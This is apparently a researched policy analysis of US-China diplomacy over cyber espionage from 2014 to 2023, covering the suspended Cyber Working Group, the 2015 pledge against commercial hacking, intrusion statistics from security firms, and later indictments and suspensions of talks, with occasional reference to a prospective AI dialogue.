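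The military contacts had looked more at risk, since the accused men were serving officers. China's top general had visited Washington the week before the indictment, and the Chinese navy was about to join the American-led Rim of the Pacific exercise for the first time. Robert Daly, an American China specialist, worried on the website ChinaFile that Beijing would cancel such exchanges, but the Chinese ships took part that summer as planned. When Obama visited Beijing in November, the two governments announced agreements on notifying each other of major military activities and on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they encountered each other. Both subjects had been on their agenda since at least July 2013.

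For comparison, the two governments also created a Climate Change Working Group in April 2013, the same month as the Cyber Working Group, and both groups reported to the annual dialogue that July. At the dialogue, the governments agreed to work together on vehicles, electricity grids and carbon capture, and told the climate group to carry out its proposals. The climate group was still reporting in July 2014 (U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group, 2014), and that November Obama and Xi jointly announced national targets for greenhouse gas emissions.

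Officials from the two countries kept meeting at multilateral events, even on cyber issues. On 5 June, less than three weeks after the suspension, China and the United Nations opened a workshop on cybersecurity in Beijing. In his speech, Vice Foreign Minister Li Baodong attacked the double standards of "an individual country". The State Department's deputy coordinator for cyber issues attended anyway and spoke about American policy, according to the U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *China Uses UN Conference to Promote Its Vision of Cyberspace* (2014).

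The unofficial dialogue paused after its eighth session in May 2013, when the official talks were about to begin, and did not meet again until February 2015. Harold and colleagues, whose team took part in the dialogue, attribute the pause to both the start and the end of the official talks. For about nine months after the official talks were suspended, the two countries had neither their official cyber group nor its main unofficial counterpart.

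### Whether the group was worth keeping

People immediately disagreed about how much harm the indictment had done. Chen Weihua, a China Daily journalist, argued in the ChinaFile discussion that it had destroyed the mood for talks and a mechanism that both governments had worked hard to set up. Citizen Lab's *US Indictment of Chinese Military Hackers* called the group an important forum. Segal judged at the end of 2014 that the group's suspension was bad for both countries, because each had an interest in avoiding cyber conflict and in stopping other attackers from damaging essential services. He thought discussions at the United Nations and elsewhere were no substitute for a bilateral channel.

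Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese internet policy, thought that Washington could have applied pressure without losing the working group. Victims could have sued the Chinese companies that used the stolen information, perhaps in Hong Kong or Singapore. If they won, the companies might have lost foreign assets or access to stock exchanges, while the two governments kept talking. Creemers admitted that proving such a case would be a nightmare and that any company that sued first might lose business in China. These serious problems help explain why companies wanted the government to act for them.

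Graham Webster, another China specialist in the same discussion, wrote that "it's no great harm if nonproductive efforts get suspended." He reasoned that the White House would not have risked the group if it had been making satisfactory progress, and that a meeting every few months was unlikely to settle questions on which each government was internally divided.

The record mostly supports Webster. The group met twice in thirteen months. It produced a list of intentions and an American briefing that the Chinese did not reciprocate, and Harold and colleagues describe the results as "meager". Michael Swaine, an American expert on Chinese security policy, had also seen little progress after the first meeting. Some of the testimony is suspect because the officials who called the talks unproductive were defending their decision to bring charges. But they had no obvious reason to invent the one-sided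 briefing, and nobody in either government has pointed to a concrete achievement that the suspension undid.

The best evidence from the Chinese side comes from interviews that the RAND researchers held in Beijing in May 2015 with more than 30 academics, analysts, military officers and officials. Many felt that official talks did little more than let each side repeat its position. One expert said cyberspace was among Washington's five main concerns about the relationship but probably not among Beijing's top ten. A government with those priorities could protest by leaving the group, which denied the Americans something they had asked for and put no trade or summit at risk.

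China gave up little by suspending the group, but many of the people interviewed seemed genuinely outraged that the United States had charged military officers. One senior figure said that Washington should beg forgiveness on its knees, as the German chancellor Willy Brandt had done in 1970 at a Warsaw memorial to Jews who had fought the Nazis. The interviews took place a year after the suspension, and Chinese experts seldom depart far from official policy on such a sensitive subject, so they may have been repeating a position that the government had settled on since. They were quite open on other points, though, and rarely denied that China conducted cyber espionage.

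China may have ended the talks because they dealt with hacking, the subject of the accusation, and not because the group had little value. It would have been embarrassing to send officials to discuss good behaviour in cyberspace with a government that had just put Chinese officers on a wanted list. China might therefore have ended even a productive group. The climate and military talks survived, which fits both explanations, since they were more useful to China and had nothing to do with the charges. The 2014 case alone cannot show whether China would have walked out of cyber talks that it valued, which is the harder question for the AI dialogue.

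The group met only twice, too few times to show what it might have become. Some Chinese scholars still wanted the two countries to work together on cyber issues. Dong Qingling, a professor in Beijing whom Harold and colleagues quote, wrote in the summer of 2014 that it was "increasingly urgent" for them to build confidence in cyberspace. Two of the senior people interviewed in 2015 suggested a group that would work continuously instead of meeting twice a year. A standing channel might have been useful in June 2015, when the theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management became public. American officials could still raise hacking at that summer's annual dialogue, but they no longer had regular counterparts whose job was to discuss it.

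James Lewis, who led the American side of the unofficial talks, thought silence was a poor way for China to change American behaviour, according to West Hawaii Today's *Chinese military unit charged with cyber-espionage against US firms*. Beijing wanted the charges dropped, which Washington was very unlikely to do. The people interviewed in 2015 insisted that formal talks could not restart while the officers were under indictment, but several suggested creating a new dialogue with another name in a different forum. The two governments did much the same after the 2015 cyber agreement. By mid-2016 they had held meetings on cybercrime and international norms in two new bodies (Kania, 2016, *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order*), while the five officers still faced charges in Pittsburgh.

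## The 2015 cyber agreement and whether it worked

In September 2015, sixteen months after China suspended the Cyber Working Group, Obama and Xi made their pledge against commercial cyber espionage. In the weeks before, American officials had told reporters that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Chinese intrusions into American networks fell steeply in these years, but according to the most detailed public count, the fall began more than a year before the agreement.

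### From the sanctions order to the summit

On 1 April 2015 Obama declared foreign cyberattacks a national emergency. The White House's *Executive Order 13694* (2015) allowed the Treasury to freeze the American property of foreigners behind attacks that seriously threatened the country's security or economy, and barred them from entering the United States. It covered large-scale theft of trade secrets, as well as people and companies abroad that used such secrets for commercial gain knowing that hackers had stolen them. The order named no country, and the Treasury did not have to warn its targets.

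The clause on companies gave Washington a new way to apply pressure. The five army officers whom prosecutors had charged in 2014 were unlikely ever to stand trial in the United States, but a large Chinese company could lose its American customers and access to its American bank accounts.

In June, American officials revealed the theft of background investigation files from the Office of Personnel Management, which exposed the data of more than 22 million people, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). Officials blamed China, though intelligence director James Clapper later said the United States was not completely sure, according to emptywheel's *Cyber-Unicorn Journalists Shocked the Unicorn Didn't Appear, Again*. The administration decided it had to retaliate and spent the summer struggling to find a way to do so without escalating the conflict. Sanctions over trade secrets had the advantage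 of not punishing China for something American agencies also did.

At the end of August, the press reported that the sanctions were nearly ready. Paletta and Davis (2015) wrote in *White House Readying Sanctions Plan Against Chinese Firms for Cybertheft* that officials expected to target about five companies and that several agencies were well advanced in their planning. Fortune (2015) reported that a decision could come within two weeks, which would be shortly before Xi's first state visit to Washington.

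Some Americans thought the threat of sanctions was empty. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, pointed out in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft* (2015) that the administration had been considering them for years and had done little. He expected symbolic sanctions at most, because American companies would suffer if the conflict escalated. He also thought officials weakened deterrence each time they told a reporter they had not made up their minds.

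Beijing took the threat more seriously than Goldsmith did. Within ten days of the reports, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw China's domestic security agencies, to Washington as his special envoy. Meng stayed from 9 to 12 September and met Susan Rice, the national security adviser, and the head of the FBI. The White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015) also lists the Treasury, which would have imposed any sanctions, among the departments at the talks.

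The two sides had still not settled the details the night before Meng was due to leave. Junior Chinese officials went to the White House grounds at 9 p.m. but could not get past the gatehouse, so about two dozen officials and interpreters negotiated in a hotel until 3 a.m. The Americans wanted Xi to state publicly that China would not help companies steal intellectual property. This demand nearly ended the negotiations, because China had always denied stealing any. Two former US officials who took part told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing gave in because it feared sanctions would spoil Xi's visit. In return, the Americans said privately that they would not pursue sanctions.

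China Daily (2015) reported that Meng's visit had produced an "important consensus" on fighting cybercrime. But Obama kept up the pressure, and on 16 September he called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Six days later Xi told an audience in Seattle that his government would not take part in commercial theft. Lawfare noted that these remarks resembled the pledge he made beside Obama on 25 September.

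At their joint press conference, Obama said that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" He added that he could still use sanctions against hackers for past or future conduct, which is hard to reconcile with the private assurance. He may have wanted to keep the threat of sanctions in case China broke its word, or to avoid appearing to have traded it away. Xi promised to take seriously any information the Americans provided. The White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), also records a reporter asking Xi whether China would prosecute people who had hacked American businesses. Xi replied only that the two countries' law enforcement authorities would stay in contact.

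### What the two governments promised

Both governments published the terms in almost identical words. The central promise in the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) is that neither government will hack to steal intellectual property or "knowingly support" others who do. The promise extends to trade secrets and "other confidential business information", but it applies only to theft meant to give "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

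The other promises concerned cooperation. Each government would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity. As far as its laws allowed, each would also cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrimes, collect evidence and stop attacks coming from its territory, and would report back on the results. The two governments would look for shared norms of state behaviour in cyberspace and create a group of senior experts to discuss them. They would also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which was to meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that, and a hotline for problems in handling requests.

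The agreement did not restrict spying on governments, so it would not have prohibited the theft of the personnel records. *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* (Menn, 2015) reported that the agreement also left hackers free to take government secrets from private contractors. It set up no inspections or penalties.

The words "knowingly" and "intent" also left room for argument. A government could say that it knew nothing about a group of hackers, or that it wanted a stolen navigation system for its air force rather than for an aircraft manufacturer. Much of the material in the 2014 indictment, such as executives' emails about negotiations, counts as confidential business information, but a government that took such emails to prepare its trade officials could deny that it meant to help a company.

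The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also contains a broader statement that has received less attention. Among the items on technology trade, the two countries affirm that states should not misappropriate intellectual property to help their companies. The statement does not mention hacking, so it would also cover secrets stolen by a bribed employee. But the countries only "affirm" what states "should not" do, whereas in the cyber pledge they agreed on what their own governments would not do. The published terms may also be incomplete, since the Los Angeles Times described the exact details of the deal as secret.

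Opinions differed on how much Xi had conceded. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Quick Reactions to the U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement* called the concession "massive" if China kept its word. Greg Austin argued in The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements* (2015) that Xi had only put his personal authority behind denials his government had made for years. Austin was right about the wording, since Xi admitted nothing. But Beijing had never before accepted the American distinction between commercial and other spying in an agreement with Washington.

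Other governments soon wanted the same promise. China made a similar pact with the United Kingdom, and in November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, endorsed the rule at their summit in Antalya. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) calls this a landmark because the group included economic rivals as well as allies. If China broke the rule after that, it would break a promise to many countries besides the United States.

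### The ministerial dialogue and the hotline

The new dialogue had more senior leaders than the Cyber Working Group, which diplomats had run. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security now met Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security. China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, also took part. Unlike the diplomats, these officials could order an investigation.

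US and Chinese officials met in Washington on 1 December 2015, by the deadline. According to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), they agreed on guidelines for what a request for help should contain and how quickly the other side should answer. They also planned a joint exercise, which took place in April 2016.

The hotline took longer to set up. The ministers had meant to settle its scope and procedures before their second meeting, in Beijing in June 2016, but at that meeting they were still planning its first test. Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline* (2016) mentions temporary email addresses as one of the main achievements to date. The separate experts group on norms had also met by then, according to the Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level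 Joint Dialogue* (2016).

At the third meeting, in December 2016, the two sides welcomed the launch of the hotline and renewed the pledge on commercial theft. They also recommended that the dialogue meet once a year, although the presidents had promised two meetings a year. The Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) describes plans to exchange malware samples regularly and continuing work on hacking, fraud and child abuse images. This was routine police cooperation, but the working group had produced nothing comparable in its two meetings.

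### What the security companies saw

The first evidence on compliance was discouraging. On 19 October 2015, the American security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven of its customers since the agreement: five technology companies and two pharmaceutical companies. The attempts began on 26 September, the day after the agreement was announced. Addady (2015) counted 11 attempts in the firm's timeline.

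CrowdStrike's software on its customers' computers had blocked the attempts, so the hackers took nothing and the firm had to guess what they were after. It argued that the choice of victims suited the theft of trade secrets better than national security spying, and it linked the hackers to Beijing partly through their servers and software. The firm could see only attempts against its own customers, whom it did not name. It also published no comparable count from before the agreement, so readers could not tell whether 11 attempts in three weeks was many or few.

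CrowdStrike did not go as far as accusing China of breaking the agreement. *How "Hat-tribution" on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking* (Carr, 2015) quotes its co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, as saying that it was not up to the company to draw that conclusion. Jeffrey Carr, a longstanding critic of such attributions, objected that security firms could not reliably tell government hackers from independent ones, and that CrowdStrike was advertising its product in the same post. The firm did have a commercial motive, but it had also published dates, named one of the groups and told the White House what it found. A rival, FireEye, thought it was too early to call the activity economic espionage. Three weeks was also a short time for an order from Xi, if he had given one, to reach every unit and contractor.

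FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, published a much larger study, *Redline Drawn* (2016), the following June. It reviewed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, going back to early 2013. It counted 262 network compromises, or cases in which hackers had entered a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 were in American organisations and 80 were in organisations across 25 other countries.

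Active Chinese intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye had been tracking some 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but between September 2015 and June 2016 it saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. It dated the start of the decline to mid-2014. It noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and suspected that China had arranged this to avoid embarrassment.

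FireEye drew on its investigations of break-ins, its monitoring service and data from its products, which gave it a wider view than CrowdStrike had in October. But it could not count undetected intrusions, or most of those at companies that used a competitor. The monthly figures also seem to include every intrusion still under way, so a year-long intrusion would count twelve times. If companies removed intruders faster after 2013, the count would have fallen even if hackers broke in just as often.

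More seriously, FireEye did not measure compliance with the pledge. Its totals include government bodies, which the pledge did not cover, and it often could not tell whether stolen data would serve an army or a company. Among the corporate intrusions it listed after the agreement, hackers entered the networks of several semiconductor firms in spring 2016, but FireEye saw no theft. At an American technology company, they collected data on navigation software and apparently prepared to remove it. Both cases might have been breaches of the pledge, but FireEye could not prove it.

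The Cipher Brief gives similar figures for economic espionage alone. It reports more than 60 active Chinese operations in 2013 and just over 30 by early 2015, with a further decline in the months before the summit. After the agreement, the number fell from about two dozen to a handful. By these figures, roughly half the decline came before Obama signed the sanctions order.

CrowdStrike's Alperovitch also reported a large fall, telling the Los Angeles Times in spring 2017 that Chinese hacking of American companies had dropped by more than 90 per cent in a year and a half, which would place the drop after the agreement. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) had reported that FireEye found a 90 per cent fall over the two years to mid-2016. The two companies had different customers and may have counted different things, so their percentages don't show when most of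 the fall took place. CrowdStrike's report is still significant because the firm had raised the alarm in October 2015.

American officials became somewhat more positive over time. Clapper was sceptical when a senator questioned him days after the summit, according to the Observer Research Foundation. By June 2016, according to Sanger's (2016) *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's account of an earlier decline in Chinese cyberattacks, and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. Even so, Rice stressed the importance of "fully adhering" to the commitments when she met Guo that December, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2016). The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) still found fairly limited evidence of obvious violations, and added that the vague terms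 made violations hard to prove. Washington's accusations from 2017 on belong to a later stage of the dispute.

### Why the hacking fell

The order of events rules out some simple answers. Most of the dates below come from FireEye's chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2013 | Xi promises to pursue corrupt officials of every rank |
| February 2013 | Mandiant publishes its report on Unit 61398 |
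| February 2014 | Xi takes charge of a new leading group on internet security |
| April 2014 | FireEye counts more than 70 active intrusions |
| May 2014 | The United States charges five PLA officers |
| June 2014 | The PLA sets up a research centre for cyberspace intelligence |
| August 2014 | The United States charges Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of military aircraft designs |
| April 2015 | Obama signs the sanctions order |
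| September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the agreement |
| December 2015 | The PLA moves its cyber forces into a new Strategic Support Force |
| May 2016 | FireEye counts fewer than five active intrusions |

The indictments fit the timing of the decline best. It began within weeks of the charges against the five officers, and Su Bin's case showed that civilians could be prosecuted too. FireEye thought that Beijing had probably taken these measures far more seriously than American sceptics did. But Xi was tightening his control over China's cyber forces in the same months, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. Publicity may also have led some hackers to hide better. After a report exposed one group's favourite tool in late 2014, the group developed replacements that were harder to detect.

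The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline. It may explain part of the further drop in mid-2015, and it very probably explains why Xi made the pledge. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the threat seemed to have worked, but wondered whether China had only made a tactical move to protect the summit. The numbers stayed low in 2016, which counts against a purely tactical move, since hackers who were only waiting for the summit to end could have returned in autumn 2015.

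The new military structure also cannot have caused the early decline, because China announced the Strategic Support Force a year and a half after intrusions began to fall. Preparations for the reorganisation might have contributed, however. Units that expected to lose their staff or independence may have stopped taking on new work, and commanders who were centralising control of hacking had reason to end operations that served no strategic purpose.

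Some experts told the Los Angeles Times that Xi had a more specific motive for that, which was to stop military officials from using state hackers to enrich themselves and their friends. The 2014 indictment had described an arrangement of this kind, in which an officer did programming work for a state-owned company. The Cipher Brief concluded that China had only promised to give up operations it no longer wanted. This is plausible, but Xi had been campaigning against corruption for more than a year before intrusions peaked, so the campaign alone does not explain why they fell when they did.

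FireEye also found no sign of a coordinated change in how the groups worked. One group kept attacking chemical companies with the same tools from mid-2014 until the study appeared. Another stopped breaking into American organisations but still used American servers to attack targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. This looks more like many groups responding to different pressures, some of them with little connection to the government, than like a single order from Xi.

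Some hackers moved to other targets. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab told Reuters (2016) that groups using Chinese-language tools had turned to Russia, India, Japan and South Korea since late 2015. One group had apparently stopped attacking American energy companies, the kind of hacking Washington had complained about, and started spying on Russian diplomats.

Stealth is the hardest explanation to test, because the better the hackers hid, the fewer intrusions FireEye would have counted. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused, calculated, and still successful". CrowdStrike made a similar point about later intrusions in the title *An End to “Smash-and-Grab” and a Move to More Targeted Approaches*. Stealth therefore probably explains some of the apparent fall. But the groups had been careless and easy to detect for years, and it is unlikely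 that nearly all of them learned to hide within two years, especially when FireEye could still watch some of them using their old tools.

The most likely explanation is that Xi was already bringing military hackers under control for his own reasons, and the indictments made their private or low-value work more embarrassing to him. The threat of sanctions then gave him a reason to turn that change into a public promise. If so, the agreement did not cause most of the fall in hacking, though it may have helped make it last.

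### What the threat added to the publicity

Washington publicly accused China in both 2014 and 2015, with opposite effects on the talks. In 2014, prosecutors had already filed the charges when Beijing heard about them, and they were unlikely to withdraw them whatever China offered. In 2015, Washington was still only planning sanctions, so China could prevent them. China also had a deadline, because Xi would not have wanted to stand beside Obama on the White House lawn in the same month that Washington punished Chinese companies.

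The Americans had also asked for something Xi could give, a one-sentence public statement that China could present as its existing policy. They did not insist on a confession, the return of stolen files or a trial. The new dialogue let both governments resume talks without reviving the group that China had walked out of. The administration had no comparable rule to ask for over the personnel records.

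The claim that Beijing was frightened comes mainly from American negotiators, who had reason to be proud of their work, but Meng's hurried trip supports it. It is harder to tell which part of the American approach mattered most, because the threat, the demand and the state visit coincided. A leader who cared less about the visit might have ignored the threat, and Goldsmith's doubts about whether Obama would have imposed sanctions were never tested.

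The same pressure was hard to keep up after the visit. Robert Silvers, a former homeland security official, called the agreement "fragile" in 2017 and thought China might reconsider it if it felt cornered on other matters. Adam Segal likewise thought Beijing could use hacking to show displeasure over trade or Taiwan. By then Donald Trump was president, and it was unclear whether his administration would continue the dialogue, whose next ministerial meeting was due in Beijing in June.

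## Accusations and talks from 2017 to 2023

From 2017 to 2023, Washington repeatedly accused China of hacking. Beijing denied it each time but, unlike in 2014, does not seem to have suspended any official talks in response. The only spying dispute that clearly interrupted diplomacy in these years was over a balloon, which led Washington to postpone a meeting. Beijing broke off several sets of talks in August 2022, but because of Taiwan.

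### A dialogue that lapsed

The Trump administration continued the cyber dialogue for at least one more meeting. At their first meeting, at Mar-a-Lago in April 2017, Trump and Xi agreed on four regular dialogues. One of these, on law enforcement and cybersecurity, replaced the ministerial talks on cybercrime. The US attorney general, the acting homeland security secretary and Guo Shengkun led its first session on 4 October. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, both sides reaffirmed the 2015 pledge and kept the hotline for urgent incidents. But the agenda now also covered deportations, drugs and fugitives, and the only deadline the ministers set was for a procedure to identify people awaiting deportation and issue their travel documents.

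The two governments hoped to meet again in 2018 to measure their progress. They do not seem to have met, though neither announced a suspension of the talks. Espionage may have had little to do with the missed meeting, since the two countries were by then fighting over trade.

However, hacking was part of the trade fight. In spring 2018, a report by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) said that China had violated the 2015 pledge. The report was issued under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices, and tariffs followed within months. The State Department was more cautious. In July it was still "monitoring" China's conduct and might look for chances to keep talking, according to Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. Both offices had a stake in the matter, since USTR was making the case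 for tariffs and the State Department had a diplomatic relationship to protect.

When asked that November whether China was violating the agreement, Rob Joyce of the NSA said "We think they are", but added that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. A government can break a promise and still behave much better than it did before making it, which a formal finding of violation does not convey.

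Other talks continued that autumn. *A Deal is Struck in Buenos Aires* (2019) records that the Diplomatic and Security Dialogue, another of the four dialogues agreed at Mar-a-Lago, held its second round in Washington. It also records a temporary setback in military relations after the United States sanctioned the Chinese army's Equipment Development Department for buying Russian weapons. Those sanctions seem to have disrupted official contact more than any hacking charge did that year.

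### Charges during a trade truce

On 1 December 2018, Trump and Xi agreed on a 90-day truce in the trade war. The United States would postpone raising its tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10 to 25 per cent, according to Brown and Lim (2018), in *SinoTech*. On the same day, Canadian police arrested a senior executive of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei at the United States' request.

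On 20 December the Justice Department announced charges against two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. It said they belonged to the hacking group APT10 and had worked with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security. The group had allegedly broken into managed service providers, which store and protect data for other companies, and from there into their clients' networks. Caixin Global's *U.S. Claim of Broad Spying Campaign Prompts Chinese Rebuke* (2018) reported that 45 American companies and government agencies were victims.

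American officials differed slightly on whether this violated the 2015 pledge. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that the alleged conduct did, while the secretaries of state and homeland security said only that they were "concerned" that it did. The timing supported Rosenstein, because the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* alleged thefts that continued into 2018. His evidence of a commercial motive was weaker. He pointed out that many recent victims worked in industries that China had said it wanted to develop, but an intelligence service might choose the same targets for military reasons.

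Rosenstein wanted China to stop the hacking and keep its promise. Beijing demanded that Washington withdraw the charges "so as to avoid serious damage to bilateral relations". Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had joined the accusation, and Lee and Huang warned in *Will allegations of Chinese hacking derail efforts to end trade war?* that the dispute could derail the trade talks.

American and Chinese officials still met in Beijing less than three weeks after the charges, and they extended the talks by a day, to 9 January. Vice Premier Liu He, who was due to lead the next round, made an unexpected appearance, according to Brown and Lim (2019) in *SinoTech*. China had also resumed buying American soybeans and lowered its tariffs on American cars.

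Washington had helped by limiting the punishment. Brown and Lim report that it considered financial sanctions on the Chinese organisations involved but dropped the idea to protect the negotiations. Several people told the China analyst Bill Bishop that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin was worried about Beijing's reaction. In Sinocism's *New round of US charges against Chinese*, Bishop drily called this "an interesting assessment of leverage". According to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025), Washington made a similar choice in late 2025, when it halted plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security to avoid endangering another trade truce.

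Without sanctions, the accusation was easier for Beijing to tolerate, but it put little pressure on Beijing to change. Unlike in 2015, Xi faced no penalty that he could avert with a promise. Some analysts thought the repeated indictments mainly showed how poorly the United States could defend itself.

### What the Phase One deal changed

The trade talks ended in the Phase One agreement, which the two governments signed on 15 January 2020. Its chapter on intellectual property required China to make it easier for companies to act against people who steal trade secrets.

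The trade agreement required China to let victims of trade-secret theft sue any person or organisation. According to USTR's fact sheet, *Economic and Trade Agreement Between the United States of America*, only those directly involved in making or selling goods and services had previously been liable, which left out individual hackers and former employees. China also had to add "electronic intrusions" to its list of acts that count as trade-secret theft.

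Other articles made trade-secret cases easier for companies to win. Under USTR's *Economic and Trade Agreement*, if a company shows that the accused had access to its secret, or a chance to obtain it, and used materially the same information, the accused has to show that it did not steal the secret. Chinese judges can also treat the use or attempted use of a secret as urgent and order the accused to stop before the trial.

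China also agreed to stop requiring proof of actual losses before a criminal investigation could begin. Until it made this change, victims could count the cost of resecuring their computers as a loss. Another article covered the confidential information that government officials often see when companies apply for licences. It required China to limit what officials could ask for, keep experts with ties to competitors from seeing the material, and punish anyone who leaked it.

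Almost all the changes were on the Chinese side. In six of the seven articles on trade secrets, the United States only affirmed that its existing law gave equivalent protection.

Bloomberg's *U.S. Hacking Charges Show China Trade Deal’s Unfinished Business* pointed out that the deal contained no new promise by either government about its own hacking. An American company could in theory sue an APT10 hacker in a Chinese court, but it would be asking Chinese judges to rule against someone who allegedly worked with China's intelligence service. The new rules were much more useful against a rival company or a dishonest employee.

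The hacking dispute contributed indirectly to the agreement, because USTR's finding on the 2015 pledge helped justify the tariffs, which gave Beijing a reason to negotiate. The APT10 charges themselves probably did not lead to these provisions, since Washington had already been complaining about trade secrets for years.

Less than a month after the signing, the Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese army with stealing the personal information of about 145 million Americans from Equifax, a credit reporting company. Beijing denied the accusation and brought up Snowden again. The Phase One talks continued after this dispute too. Officials were supposed to review the deal every six months, and they met in August 2020. They did not hold another such meeting for at least the next nine months, but the pandemic and a change of president could explain the gap on their own.

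### The Exchange hack and the Tianjin visit

In early March 2021 Microsoft revealed that hackers had been exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software, and blamed Chinese spies. The US government waited until 19 July to publicly attribute the hack. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) said with "a high degree of confidence" that the hackers were affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers had broken into tens of thousands of computers and networks around the world.

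On the same day, US prosecutors announced charges against four people over an older campaign that included the theft of Ebola vaccine research, and three US agencies published an advisory on Chinese hacking methods. The White House also accused hackers working for the ministry of extorting money from companies for their own profit. It said it had already raised the Exchange hack privately with senior Chinese officials, but it made no specific public demand and announced no sanctions.

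The European Union, Britain and NATO also issued statements about the Microsoft Exchange hack. *The Descent Continues* (Glaser, 2021) says that all three stopped short of blaming the Chinese government. This seems wrong for Britain, since *U.S. and global allies blame China for Microsoft Exchange hack attack* (Follain, Leonard and Mehrotra, 2021) reports that Britain joined Washington in attributing the hack to people affiliated with that government.

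China's Foreign Ministry said the accusation was "made up out of thin air", told Washington to drop the charges and accused the CIA of hacking Chinese targets for 11 years. But its spokesman gave no sign of retaliation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China rejects Microsoft hacking charges, accuses U.S. of cyberespionage* (2021).

Two days after the attribution, the State Department announced that its deputy secretary, Wendy Sherman, would visit Tianjin, China, that weekend. She would be the most senior Biden administration official to visit the country so far. The department had announced the rest of her Asian tour earlier, and there was talk that China had at first offered her only lower-ranking officials. *U.S. Deputy Secretary of State and China's foreign minister to meet* (Lee, 2021) reports that American officials would not confirm this and said only that she would not have gone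 without a promise of access to senior people.

Sherman met Foreign Minister Wang Yi on 26 July, a week after the attribution. She raised cyberattacks, Hong Kong, Xinjiang, Taiwan and many other issues. Chinese officials gave her a list of 16 things they wanted the United States to correct and another of 10 Chinese concerns. Glaser found only one apparent point of agreement, that the two governments should keep talking. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman* (2021) also reports that Wang called for "constant dialogues" to manage differences.

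The meeting achieved little, but the hacking dispute was probably not the main reason. In the two weeks before it, Washington had also warned companies about doing business in Xinjiang and Hong Kong and repeated its rejection of most Chinese claims in the South China Sea. Neither side expected much from the visit. Still, Beijing received a senior American official a week after the United States and its allies jointly denounced China.

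### The Taiwan suspensions of 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. Beijing claims the island as its territory and had warned her not to go. On 5 August China's Foreign Ministry announced eight measures in response. It cancelled calls between regional military commanders, regular defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea with the United States. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal migrants, criminal legal assistance, transnational crime and drugs.

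No hacking accusation had led to a suspension of talks this broad. Military contacts and climate work had both continued after the 2014 indictment. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, but military talks resumed only after the presidents' Woodside summit a year later.

Beijing also froze arms control talks for a reason unrelated to espionage, the 1999 embassy bombing. Counting only the talks that stopped after a theft accusation would therefore give a poor idea of how often and why talks stop. An AI dialogue could still end over Taiwan even if neither government ever accused the other of theft.

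### The balloon and the stolen emails

Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due in Beijing in early February 2023 to follow up the meeting in Bali. No American secretary of state had visited since 2018. On 2 February the Pentagon confirmed that it was tracking a Chinese surveillance balloon over Montana, where people had already photographed it from the ground.

Blinken postponed his trip the next day, hours before he was due to leave. He called the balloon a violation of American sovereignty but told Beijing he would come when conditions allowed. China expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. On 4 February an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina, and China then refused a call from the US defence secretary. Republicans criticized Biden for not shooting it down sooner, and the House condemned China by 419 votes to none.

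Blinken reached Beijing on 18 June, more than four months late because of the balloon. His trip was the most important American visit to China in years. Later that month the Pentagon said it believed the balloon had not collected intelligence while it was over the United States.

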